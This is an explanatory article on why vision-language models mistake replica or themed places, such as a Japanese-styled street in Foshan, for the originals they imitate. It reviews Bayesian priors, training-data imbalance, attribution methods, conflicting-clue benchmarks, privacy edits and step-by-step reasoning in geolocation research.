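Suppose that five features like those on the Foshan street (Japanese shop signs, lanterns, a Japanese road sign, a bus stop and a taxi) each appear in 80% of photographs of streets in Japan and 20% of photographs of ordinary Chinese streets. Each feature then favours Japan by 4 to 1. If the features were independent, together they would favour Japan by 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

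A third possibility is a Japanese-themed street in China, where all five features would be expected together because one designer chose to imitate Japan. In the table, this possibility starts with a small probability. The table then adds a clue against Japan, a menu in simplified Chinese, which is 50 times as likely on either kind of Chinese street as in Japan.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of showing all five features | Probability after the five features | Probability after the menu |
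|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street in Japan | 50% | 32.8% | 97.2% | 41% |
| Ordinary Chinese street | 49.5% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Japanese-themed street in China | 0.5% | 90% | 2.7% | 57% |

After the five features, Japan is still by far the most likely answer, because themed streets are rare. The menu then raises China's total probability to 59%. A model that considered only Japan and ordinary Chinese streets, with equal starting probabilities, would still give Japan 95% after seeing the menu. It would count one designer's decision as five separate pieces of evidence, and the menu would be too weak to outweigh them.

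More Japanese features would make that model more confident, although they do little to distinguish a street in Japan from an imitation. This suggests that a more thorough imitation could raise both the score and the chance of an error.

Real neural networks can multiply clues in this way, but they do not have to. The last layer of a standard classifier adds contributions to each logit, which has the same effect as multiplying odds, so overcounting can happen there. Earlier layers, however, can combine features, and could learn that a certain mixture is typical of themed streets if they had enough training examples, which are scarce. No published experiment appears to have measured how much overcounting contributes to errors on real themed streets.

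### Crowded neighbours in retrieval

A system that searches stored photographs has no explicit prior, but the number of photographs of each place can have much the same effect. Suppose it stores the same 980 photographs of the original and 20 of the copy, and a new photograph of the copy is, on average, equally similar to both groups. If the closest match is random, it will show the original 98% of the time. The five closest matches will all show the original about 90% of the time, so checking a few more matches would rarely reveal the error.

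The larger group also tends to produce a higher score, because the best of many random similarities is usually higher than the best of a few. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, the best of 980 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.9 for the best of 20. So a high similarity can partly reflect how many pictures of the original the system had to choose from.

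However, retrieval can overcome the imbalance more easily than the classifier in the first example. If one of the 20 photographs shows the same shopfront from a similar angle, it may match the new picture more closely than any of the 980. Because one very close match is enough, adding a few well-chosen photographs could help a retrieval system more than a classifier.

Published evidence on crowding is general and does not come from look-alike scenes. *GeoRanker* (2025) describes a system that ranks possible locations and reports that the pictures the system placed within 1 km often show distinctive features such as landmark buildings. The paper attributes this partly to the popularity of such places, which makes visually similar pictures easier to retrieve. If a picture showed a copy of one of those landmarks, pictures of the original would be easier to retrieve for the same reason, which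 would favor the wrong location.

### Famous names in captions and text

A VLM learns about places from words as well as pictures. *VILA* (2023), a study of how to train VLMs, describes a common design. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, a small connecting network adapts them, and a language model receives them alongside the text. The language model is usually trained on text alone first, then on pictures with captions or on web pages that mix text and pictures.

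On web pages that mix text and pictures, the surrounding text often provides most of the information needed to predict the next words. *VILA* found that training penalties were much lower on whole pages than on the same pages split into single pictures, each with its own text. It interprets this as a sign that pictures add little information on such pages. In an article about a holiday in Paris, for example, a model can predict "Paris" after "Eiffel Tower in" without using the photograph.

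The famous name is therefore a likely continuation for a picture of a copy, because the picture resembles many that appeared with that name and the words describing it often appear near that name too. Even pages about the copy tend to mention the original. For instance, the Apple Daily headline about the Foshan street contains both "Tokyo" and "China", while ordinary articles about Tokyo would not normally mention Foshan.

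Research outside geolocation gives this account some support. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted the names of 215 countries and territories in the text used to train OLMo-2-13B, an open language model. A few names, such as the United States and France, appeared far more often than most. Countries with larger areas also tended to appear more often, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so choosing the more frequent name would be a workable rule for guessing which of two countries is larger. The task involved no photographs, but a model that chose the more familiar name when asked where a photograph was taken would be using a similar rule.

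*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that models trained on images and text performed better on concepts that appeared more often in their training data. The relationship was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in examples improved performance by a similar amount. If this also held for copied places, going from 20 to 200 photographs of a copy would help about as much as going from 200 to 2,000. This is an extrapolation, because the study tested general visual concepts.

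### How uneven are the training data?

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent count of training images by country. It covers three large collections of images with English captions, all commonly used to train VLMs and image generators. The researchers sampled captions containing at least one of 20 ordinary words, such as "house", "road" and "beach", used a language model to find the country each caption referred to, and removed pictures that did not show the named object. On 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand, the method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93.

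The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions with a location. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). Shares also varied by language. South America's share was 26.4% in Spanish captions, and Japan was the most common country in Japanese ones.

These figures do not give the ratio of original to copy for any look-alike scene. Basu and colleagues did not study Chinese captions, so their results cannot be used to compare Japan and China in both countries' languages. More than half of the English captions gave no location, and the counts depend on what the captions mention rather than where the photographs were taken.

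The number of photographs from a country may also be a poor guide to how often a particular look appears in them. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.54, between the number of pictures from a country and how varied they were. In one of the collections, Norway had more pictures than Mexico, but the captions for Norway were mostly about mountains, views and bridges. Similarly, a model could be trained on more photographs of China than of Japan, but most of those showing lantern-lit alleys with Japanese signs, like the Foshan street, could still be from Japan.

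Geolocation test sets are also geographically uneven, which affects how researchers judge the models. According to *X Marks the Spot* (2026), 77% of the locations in YFCC4k, a common test set of Flickr photographs, are in North America and Europe and 1.7% are in Africa, a distribution similar to that of the training data. A model that favours well-represented places will usually be right on such a test. *Pinpoint* (2026) describes a similar bias towards English-speaking, densely populated regions in three Flickr-based datasets, two of them used for testing. It contrasts these with the OpenStreetView-5M test set, which has at most one image from each map square. Evenly spread tests like this are better at exposing a strong prior, although they do not necessarily include copies of better-known places.

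### Do models favour well-represented places?

The clearest evidence that they do comes from comparisons between cities within a country. Huang and colleagues built the FairLocator benchmark from 1,200 Street View images of 111 cities in 43 countries. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, LLaMA-3.2-11B and LLaVA-v1.6-13B on it, again with three answers per image.

Half of the benchmark covered ten large cities in each of six countries, with ten images per city. An unbiased model could make many mistakes on these images, but it should not name one city far more often than the others. For the Nigerian images, GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 131 times (43.7% of its answers), although only 10% of the images were from Lagos. It never named Nnewi or Uyo, two of the other cities in the set. For the Brazilian images, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" 181 times (60.3% of its answers), although again only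 10% of the images were from that city.

Most of these answers must have been wrong. With ten images and three answers for each, at most 30 answers of "Lagos" could be correct, so at least 101 of the 131 were errors. For São Paulo, at least 151 of the 181 were errors. Both models usually recognised the country. GPT-4o was right about Nigeria in 81.3% of its answers, and Gemini was right about Brazil in 96.0%. The bias appeared when they had to choose a city, for which they presumably had weaker clues.

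Bayes' rule predicts this pattern when the prior is strong and the evidence is weak. The pattern may be partly sensible, because people probably take many more photographs in Lagos than in Nnewi. Favouring Lagos could therefore raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, although a person who uploads a picture from Nnewi would still get the wrong answer. It could also lower accuracy on a benchmark that weights all ten cities equally.

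The other half of FairLocator tested the four models on 60 large cities. On average, they named the right city 52.4% of the time for cities with more than 10 million people and 38.5% of the time for smaller ones. The difference between richer and poorer cities was smaller (48.8% versus 41.7%).

Newer models also tend to guess the largest city. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested ten VLMs available in April 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 1,080 street scenes from South Korea. The scenes came from four equal groups: Seoul, regional centres such as Busan and Daejeon, cities around Seoul, and smaller towns and rural counties. In most errors, the models placed images from the regional centres or the cities around Seoul in Seoul itself. Mistaking a surrounding city for Seoul may be understandable and only a short distance off, but Busan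 is more than 300 km away. There appear to be no comparable figures for the leading models of 2026.

Other studies link errors to a place's population density or its share of the training data, rather than to how often models name it. *GT-Loc* (2025) found that median errors tended to be larger in sparsely populated areas. Zhou and colleagues describe several failures of their own model, HoloGeo, on an ordinary test set. Many of those pictures came from countries uncommon in the training data, and the model confused them with more familiar places that look similar. These cases are closer to look-alike errors, but they are selected examples.

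None of this establishes that the training ratio causes the errors. Sparsely populated areas also have fewer signs and buildings, so their photographs may contain fewer clues. Astruc and colleagues found only a weak correlation between image density and error, which is consistent with other causes. The models also succeed in established Chinatowns, so a strong association with China does not always determine their answer.

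Huang and colleagues say they did not investigate the cause of the bias. They hypothesise that it comes from imbalanced training data, and propose testing this by comparing how well models trained in China and in the United States recognise Chinese cities. The Korean study allows a rough version of that comparison because it included HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver. HyperCLOVA X placed 37.7% of the images within 20 km, about the same as GPT-4o, and 3.75% within 1 km, compared with 7.6% for GPT-4o. These results give no sign that the Korean company's model had an advantage, but the models differ in many other ways, and it is unclear how much Korean material each was trained on.

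A better test would be to train the same model several times, changing only the number of photographs of the copy. If imbalance is the main cause, the score for the original should fall as that number rises, roughly as Bayes' rule predicts.

### Missing, unperceived and underweighted clues

A strong prior matters most when the other evidence has little effect. The picture may not contain a deciding clue, the model may fail to detect a clue that is there, or it may detect the clue but give it too little weight. All three cases can produce the same answer and score, but they need different remedies.

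| Cause | How to check for it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No deciding clue in the picture | Ask people who know both places whether they can tell them apart from the picture alone | Another photograph, information about its source, or abstention |
| Clue present but not perceived | Ask the model to read or describe that part of the picture, then repeat with an enlarged crop | Higher resolution, cropping, better text recognition |
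| Clue perceived but underweighted | See whether the model describes the clue correctly and still names the original | More training on copies, or training that rewards the use of several clues |

**No deciding clue.** A tight crop of the ironwork on an Eiffel Tower replica may contain nothing that distinguishes it from the original. The odds then stay at the ratio of originals to copies in the training data, and a better model would not necessarily give a better answer. In the first worked example, 98% for the original would be the correct score if the picture came from the same mixture as the training data. The score would mislead only a user whose pictures include a larger share of copies, and that user would need to supply the missing information.

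**The model may not perceive a clue.** In Bayes' rule, a clue that the model does not perceive has the same effect as one that isn't there. Small clues can disappear when a system shrinks a picture. *VILA*'s final models used images 336 pixels wide, up from 224 to preserve detail. If the tea menu on the Foshan street took up one-thirtieth of a photograph's width, it would be about 11 pixels wide at that resolution, too small to read. Current models accept much larger images, but a distant sign or number plate can still be too small or blurred. Models can also misperceive larger text, as when Gemini confused the writing systems in the Singapore alley.

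**The model may underweight a clue.** Suppose a menu favours the copy by 100 to 1, but the model treats it as favouring the copy by only 10 to 1. With starting odds of 49 to 1 for the original, the model gives the original a probability of 83%, when the evidence supports 33%. This could happen because the model saw too few copies to learn how strong the clue is, or because it overcounted the features that point to the original.

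The most direct evidence of underweighting comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared three versions of each photograph: the whole picture, the picture with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. They had a model name a place from the landmark alone, then measured how much the landmark changed that place's probability and its odds relative to the true place. One example is an Eiffel-like tower in Hangzhou. The model named France when shown only the tower, and including the tower in the full picture made France more probable relative to the true location.

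The true location did relatively better once the tower was masked, so the surroundings contained some information the model could use. The model may still have given the wrong answer for the masked image. Masking also changes the picture, so this evidence comes from an edited image of a real look-alike scene.

Across the benchmark's 3,000 photographs, the landmark raised the wrong place's log-probability by a median of 2.37 and its log-odds relative to the true place by a median of 0.28. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the landmark made the wrong place about 11 times as probable but raised its odds relative to the true place by a factor of only about 1.3. This suggests that on many pictures the landmark made both places more probable, perhaps by making the model surer of the general region. The benchmark includes only pictures on which the landmark had a harmful effect, so these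 figures don't measure how often such effects occur.

Zhou and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced several models' answers, and found that these were mainly landmarks. They conclude that the models neglect the wider scene. Such maps cannot easily show whether a model failed to perceive a clue or gave it too little weight, because the clue would have little influence on the answer in either case.

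The checks in the table have a similar limit. A model that reads a menu correctly when asked about it may still have ignored the menu when it named the location. Repeating the original question with the menu's text included would help identify the cause. If the answer changes from Japan to China, the model can interpret the clue and probably missed it in the image. If the answer is still Japan, the model more likely gave the clue too little weight.

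## Which clues win when the clues in a picture disagree?

The clues on a themed street point to two countries. A photograph of the Foshan street might show Japanese signs, lanterns and a taxi, but also a Chinese menu and a Guangdong number plate. If a model answers "Tokyo", the answer does not show which clues it used. Researchers can investigate this by mapping the regions that influenced the score, covering parts of the picture, or changing one clue and leaving the rest alone. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a themed street, so the evidence comes from ordinary street scenes and edited images.

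### How researchers trace an answer to a clue

An attribution map shows how much each region of a picture contributed to the score for one particular answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, works on convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier. Inside such a network, a set of grids called feature maps records where in the picture various learned patterns appear. For a given place c, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for c would rise if pattern k were slightly stronger, and averages this over the grid to get a weight wₖ. It then adds up the feature maps Aₖ:

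map for c = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

The maximum removes regions that count against c. Because each answer has its own map, a researcher could draw one for Japan and one for China from the same photograph. If the menu stood out on the map for China, that would suggest the network had detected it even though it chose Japan. But the map would not show whether the lettering, the colour or the shape of the menu mattered. These maps are also coarse, so a small menu can merge with the lantern beside it.

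A deletion test covers a region and measures how far the score or accuracy falls. An insertion test covers everything except that region. Both test whether the model depends on a region, but they can mislead when several clues support the same answer. In an invented example, a model adds up evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of Japan against China. The signs contribute +3, the lanterns +2, the taxi +2 and the menu −3.

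| Change to the photograph | Log-odds for Japan | Probability of Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| Cover the lanterns | 2 | 88% |
| Cover the Japanese signs | 1 | 73% |
| Cover the menu | 7 | 99.9% |
| Replace the signs with equally strong Chinese ones | −2 | 12% |

The signs are the strongest evidence for Japan, but covering them does not change the answer, so a researcher who recorded only the answer might wrongly conclude that the signs did not matter. Replacing them with Chinese signs has twice the effect of covering them, because it removes 3 points for Japan and adds 3 for China.

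Covering part of a picture also creates an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the patch itself. Comparing the result with random patches of similar size helps to separate this effect from the loss of the clue. A realistic edit that changes one clue gives more direct evidence, if the editing software changes nothing else. Even then, the result applies only to that picture and that model, and does not explain why the clue mattered.

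Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, combined attribution maps with both covering tests. They trained a classifier on 100,000 street-level photographs from the OpenStreetView-5M collection to choose between France, India and Japan. The classifier was right on 86.3% of the 600 photographs set aside for analysis. They drew attribution maps with four methods, including Grad-CAM, and used segmentation software to divide the highlighted regions into pieces that roughly matched objects, such as vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings.

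In every configuration, covering the highlighted pieces lowered accuracy more than covering random pieces of similar size. Keeping only the highlighted pieces also preserved more accuracy than keeping only random ones. The maps therefore locate evidence that this classifier uses. The results also depended on the segmentation software. One program found few pieces and did poorly in the deletion test, probably because those pieces covered too little of the picture.

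The study does not rank types of clue, because the pieces are not labelled. It also shrank every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which would make a distant menu unreadable. France, India and Japan look quite different, so a classifier can often tell them apart without resolving any conflict between clues.

### Which clues accompany accurate answers?

Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared types of clue. They gave several VLMs 300 Google Street View panoramas from large cities and asked them to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, placing 49% of the panoramas within 1 km and 82% within 25 km. Another language model sorted the clues in Gemini's written reasoning into 16 types, and the researchers calculated the average distance error for each type.

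Transit nodes, such as railway stations, bus stops and airports, were associated with the smallest errors, followed by language and text. Vehicles, which are similar in many countries, were associated with large errors and were the clue that Gemini mentioned least often. Google blurs number plates in Street View, so this result is little evidence about how useful they are as clues.

These averages don't measure how much each clue helped, because they rely on the clues in Gemini's own explanations, and VLM explanations can omit what actually determined the answer. Clues also occur together. A station usually has its name on a sign, so the text may explain part of the apparent advantage of stations. Gemini mentioned building style in 97% of cases, which leaves almost no pictures where it wasn't mentioned for comparison. Errors may be high when vehicles are mentioned partly because a model mentions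 them when it has no better clues.

Zhang and Cheng noticed that every model's mean error was much higher than its median. They suggest that a model either finds a decisive clue and guesses close to the right place, or relies on general features and can be very far off. A Spanish colonial building, for example, might lead it to guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for some look-alike errors, since cities on different continents can share a building style.

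In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between signs and precise answers. They used 525 outdoor photographs without famous landmarks and asked the models to list the clues before searching for a location. Signs appeared in the reasoning for 69.2% of the photographs Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km, and small street furniture such as bollards and hydrants appeared in 65.7%. For photographs it placed less precisely, the most common clues were the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%) and climate (75.4%).

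Shi and colleagues left wrong locations out of this analysis, so it cannot show how often signs accompany large errors. In one such case, two models read the name of the Stags Head pub correctly but chose the wrong country.

### When a flag contradicts an object

In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) deliberately created conflicts between clues. Their test set, ConfusedTourist, starts with photographs of 243 cultural items: 181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 musical instruments. The paper reports 57 countries, but a table in its appendix lists 53. The researchers added a flag, a landmark or both from a different country to make 5,208 altered images, for a total of 5,451 including the originals.

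The test shows which of two conflicting clues has more influence on a model's answer about countries. It does not measure geolocation, because the models had to name the item and the country it originally came from. The correct answer for a bowl of Japanese food in front of the Eiffel Tower is Japan, even though the photograph was probably taken in Paris. Relying on the background would lower a model's score here but could help it locate a photograph.

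In about half of the altered images, the researchers pasted the flag or landmark into a corner, where it took up no more than a fifth of the picture's width or height, and so at most 4% of its area. For the rest, an image generator placed the item in a new scene containing the flag or landmark. The researchers took the conflicting clues from countries that were very near or very far away, or whose items had very similar or very different descriptions.

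Irawan and colleagues tested 14 model settings, eight with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six with open models from the Qwen and InternVL families. Pasted flags reduced accuracy by up to 18.4%, and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9%. The average reduction was 17.34% for generated scenes and 8.43% for pasted clues. These figures seem to be percentage points rather than relative reductions. Averaged over all 14 settings, the models named the correct country for about 52% of the original photographs and 34% of those with a pasted flag, a relative drop of about a third.

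Some individual drops were much larger. The table shows what happened when the researchers pasted in the flag of the nearest country in the set. Its fourth column gives the paper's distraction likelihood, the share of wrong answers that name the country of the added clue:

distraction likelihood = P(answer names the added clue's country | answer is wrong)

The last column multiplies this by the share of answers that were wrong, which gives the share of all answers that matched the flag.

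| Model | Right country, original | Right country, with flag | Distraction likelihood | All answers matching the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 66.7% | 49.8% | 75.5% | 38% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 63.4% | 35.1% | 80.3% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 31.3% | 91.7% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 34.1% | 81.6% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 31.4% | 85.4% | 59% |
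| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 19.4% | 95.9% | 77% |

Irawan and colleagues treat a high distraction likelihood as a sign that the added clue caused the errors. That goes slightly too far, because a model might confuse neighbouring countries even without an added flag. Pasting in landmarks from the same neighbouring countries gives a rough check. About 14% of all answers from GPT-5 at high reasoning matched the added country when the clue was a landmark, compared with 38% when it was a flag, so confusion between neighbours can't explain most of the flag's effect.

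GPT-4.1's answers also matched the flag less often when it came from a more distant country, with 27% matching for the furthest country and 63% for the nearest. A false clue seems to have more influence when the rest of the picture makes it plausible. This matters for a Japanese street in China, where many visible features could fit either country.

The generated scenes are harder to interpret because they changed the whole setting and may also have altered the item itself, which could lower accuracy even if the clues didn't conflict. The researchers gave 130 generated images an average naturalness rating of 4.49 out of 5, but a dish can look natural and still have lost the detail that identifies it.

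The researchers concluded that reasoning settings brought no significant benefit, though the detailed results varied. In the condition shown in the table, GPT-5 lost 28 percentage points with minimal reasoning and 17 with high reasoning. The researchers also told a model to judge the object itself and ignore its surroundings. This often helped, but not consistently, and in one case it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

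### Removing a clue or adding a false one

Studies of location privacy come closer to the problem of a themed street. Researchers edit small clues in a photograph to stop a model from identifying where the person sharing it has been. The results also show how models respond when a few details disagree with the rest of a real scene.

Two separate papers are called *GeoCloak*. The one by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLMs on 172 photographs like those people share on social media. The researchers chose one clue in each photograph with help from OpenAI's o3, then used an image editor to make versions with that clue removed, that clue replaced or something misleading added. The other paper, by Shi and colleagues, compared removing clues with changing several of them to point to the same false place. The table shows how often the models still found the true location.

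| Test | Unaltered | Clue or clues removed | False clue or clues introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, o3, right country | 97.7% | 95.6% | 75.9% (replaced), 71.4% (added) |
| Xu and colleagues, o3, right city | 28.6% | 22.1% | 15.4% (replaced), 13.2% (added) |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, within 750 km | 78.7% | 75.4% | 35.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, within 25 km | 48.4% | 44.0% | 9.1% |

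Removing clues had little effect on whether the models found the right country or general area. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model still placed a photograph in Columbus, Ohio, after the editor removed a prominent luxury shopfront, because other clues supported the same location. Adding a false sign moved the answer to Coral Gables, Florida.

The comparison probably understates how much one strong clue can matter. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to a clue's small size than to its estimated importance when choosing which to remove, so some of the removed clues may not have been the strongest in the picture.

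The full method of Xu and colleagues picks the edited version of a picture that moves o3's answer furthest. On these versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at naming the country fell from 99% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 89% to 39%. GPT-5's fell least, from 99% to 83%. Because the researchers selected edits that had already misled o3, these figures don't show how often an arbitrary false clue would win.

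Shi and colleagues found that consistency mattered more than the number of edits. They chose false places that suited the climate, plants and density of the original scene, then changed about three features per photograph. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. Asking an image generator to make the picture look more like the same false place, without planning which clues to alter, was less effective. GPT-5-mini placed 65.3% of those pictures within 750 km of the true location, compared with 35.6% for the planned edits.

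These accuracy figures don't show how often the edits moved answers to the intended false place. Shi and colleagues chose a false place for every photograph but measured only how far answers were from the true one. They give one example in which the edits moved a model's answer from San Diego to Sydney. Xu and colleagues did not choose specific false places. In either study, a wrong answer may mean that the model relied on the false clue or that the edit left it with too little evidence.

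In the other *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 1,779 photographs. Across 11 combinations of model and method, average city-level accuracy fell from 41.2% to 9.9% after the photographs were edited. The edits often included faint noise across the picture, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of individual clues. But on one of the four datasets, a version without the noise still reduced city-level accuracy from 24.1% to 5.1%.

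Wu and colleagues found country-level answers harder to change than city-level ones. Their system edited each picture in rounds until its own model could no longer find the true location, which typically took two rounds for the city and five for the country. Erasing an object was the last step in 37.3% of successes at city level but 16.9% at country level, where replacing text was more common. They suggest that evidence for a country is spread across the scene, so removing one object leaves much of it in place. They excluded photographs dominated by famous landmarks, so their results do not cover cases such as a picture of a replica Eiffel Tower.

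Models sometimes detect conflicts between clues. Shi and colleagues examined photographs that had been edited to hide where they were taken but that Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini could still locate precisely. In 65% of these cases, the model's reasoning identified an inconsistency and rejected the false clues. The prompt had explicitly asked the models to report contradictory clues, so they might do this less often when answering an ordinary user's question.

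Telling a model to discard conflicting clues helped only somewhat. It reduced Gemini 3 Flash's median error on the edited photographs from 1,156 km to 749 km but barely changed GPT-5-mini's. In a similar test by Wu and colleagues, the instruction raised average city accuracy on edited photographs from 11.1% to 15.9% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 43.4% to 41.6%. On a themed street, the same instruction could make a model's guess worse. The model might discard the Chinese menu as the conflicting clue because the signs, lanterns and taxi all agree with one another.

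### What this implies for a themed street

A small clue can win. The pasted flags in ConfusedTourist covered at most 4% of the picture, and in the privacy studies, editing details such as signs changed the answers. A legible menu or number plate on the Foshan street could therefore outweigh a much larger gate.

The imported features are large, and they include Japanese shop signs and road signs that are as explicit as the local text. They all point to Japan, so covering the biggest Japanese sign would probably leave plenty of other evidence for it. There are fewer local clues, so cropping out or blurring one of them could remove most of the evidence for China. A model may also treat the imported features as independent evidence, although one designer chose them all.

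A themed street also reverses the arrangement in the privacy studies, because the false clues fill much of the scene and the true ones are small. If evidence spread across a picture is hard to overcome, as Wu and colleagues found for countries, a single menu will often not be enough to reveal the true location.

The results from Shi and colleagues are more encouraging, because a few small clues could outweigh the others if they agreed with one another and suited the scene. A photograph of the Foshan street with several local clues should therefore have a better chance of being located correctly than one with only a menu, although this extrapolates from edited photographs of other places.

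The type of local clue should matter too. A menu in simplified Chinese is good evidence of Chinese-speaking customers, but restaurants in Japan also print such menus for tourists. A Guangdong number plate is much stronger evidence that the picture wasn't taken in Tokyo.

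## Do step-by-step reasoning and web search correct the mistake?

A vision-language model can write out the clues in a picture and compare them before it answers, and some systems can also search the web. In published tests, neither reliably prevents models from naming the wrong country. Reasoning helps some models and harms others. Search mainly helps models find the exact spot when the picture contains something distinctive to look up. None of these tests used themed streets.

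### Two ways to reason about one street

Suppose a photograph of the Foshan street shows Japanese signs, lanterns, a tea menu in simplified Chinese and a car with a Guangdong number plate. The table gives two invented examples of how a model might reason about it.

| Clue | Model lists the clues first | Model names Tokyo first |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese signs and lanterns | Fit Japan or an imitation of it | Confirm Tokyo |
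| Menu in simplified Chinese | Suggests Chinese customers | Must be for tourists |
| Plate beginning with 粤 | The car is registered in Guangdong | Left out, or described as a Japanese plate |
| Answer | A Japanese-themed street in Guangdong | Tokyo, Japan |

In the first case, the license plate contradicts the signs, which gives the model a reason to consider a replica. Unlike a street in Tokyo, a themed street in Guangdong explains the plate as well as all the other clues.

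The second case can arise because these models write their answers piece by piece. Once the model has written "Tokyo", phrases that fit Tokyo become more likely.

Some evidence suggests that step-by-step reasoning can correct the mistake, but it doesn't always. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini often rejected false clues when Shi and colleagues asked them to report contradictions. Opus 5, however, repeatedly reconsidered its answer for the Stags Head pub and still chose the wrong city.

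### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

The simplest test is to give a model the same photographs with and without an instruction to reason. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, using nine models and 100 private photographs, mostly from Europe, that had never been online.

They compared four prompts. The first asked only for the location. The second, a chain-of-thought prompt, asked the model to describe the scene, infer the climate and culture, narrow down the options and then answer. The third added "Let's think step by step" but still allowed only the location as output. The fourth, called ReAct, asked the model to alternate between observations and inferences. The table gives the share of answers that named the right country.

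| Model | Location only | Chain of thought | "Step by step", location only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 78% | 83% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 83% | 73% | 83% | 76% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 71% | 66% | 76% | 71% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 66% | 63% | 68% | 68% |
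| Gemma 3 4B | 76% | 49% | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 51% | 51% | 58% | 51% |

The chain-of-thought prompt lowered country accuracy for seven of the nine models and raised it for none, but many of the differences are tiny. The paper's percentages go up in steps of about 2.4 points, which would fit a test of 41 photographs rather than 100. If so, Gemini 3 Pro got one fewer photograph right with the prompt and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B got 11 fewer right, so the evidence of harm is much stronger for Gemma.

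Di Gisi and colleagues attribute the losses to the written steps, which can contain errors that override what the model first recognised. They argue that the third prompt keeps the benefit of reasoning without these errors. That is possible, but the prompts also differ in the role they give the model and the format they require. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro generate hidden reasoning by default, so the location-only prompt did not test them without reasoning.

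One failure from this study resembles those in the right-hand column of the first table. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the Sicilian harbour village of Marzamemi in Tyre, Lebanon, nearly 1,900 km away. The chain-of-thought prompt had told the model to describe the scene before naming a place, but the features it cited also fit Sicily: a flat-roofed building with arches, palm trees, warm evening light and common Mediterranean vehicles. Describing the scene first therefore does not guarantee a sound conclusion. With the ReAct prompt, the model mistook a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel, misread a boat's registration number and answered Crete.

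*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test, with 13 models and a new benchmark of 810 images called EarthWhere. For 500 panoramas, the model had to choose among four countries, most of them neighbours. For the other 310 images, taken from videos of people working out locations, it had to find a street or another precise place.

More reasoning changed accuracy little on the country questions. Going from medium to high effort raised o3's accuracy by 1.3%, while GPT-5's fell by about 1.5% with search and 2.5% without. On the street-level images, going from low to medium effort improved scores by 14.0% on scenes mostly from China and by 5.9% on scenes mostly from Europe and America. High effort brought no further gain on average.

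The researchers had removed country images with easy clues, such as flags and distinctive writing on shopfronts, so the models had less to reason about. They also describe a case of overthinking, in which GLM-4.5V inferred the right territory and coastline, then rejected its correct answer for a self-contradictory reason.

### Training a model to reason

Another approach is to train the reasoning itself. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgent*, started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and trained it on 10,000 examples of reasoning from geography experts and players of location games. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those with higher rewards, on 20,000 street-level photographs. The reward was:

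R = 1.5 × distance score + 1.0 × place-name score + 0.5 × consistency score

The distance score falls as the answer gets further from the true location, and the place-name score measures how well the wording of the address matches. For the consistency score, a second model predicts the answer from the written reasoning alone. If the reasoning describes Mediterranean vegetation and the answer is Norway, the second model will probably not predict Norway.

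The original model placed 20.0% of about 3,000 street-level test images within 750 km of their true locations. The share rose to 47.1% after training on expert reasoning and to 60.4% after reinforcement learning. The last gain reflects all three rewards and the extra photographs, so it does not measure how much consistency contributed.

The consistency score would do little to correct the mistake on a themed street. If the explanation cites Japanese signs, lanterns and a Japanese taxi, the second model would probably also answer Tokyo and give the wrong answer a high consistency score. The other two scores would penalise the answer only if the training set contained such streets.

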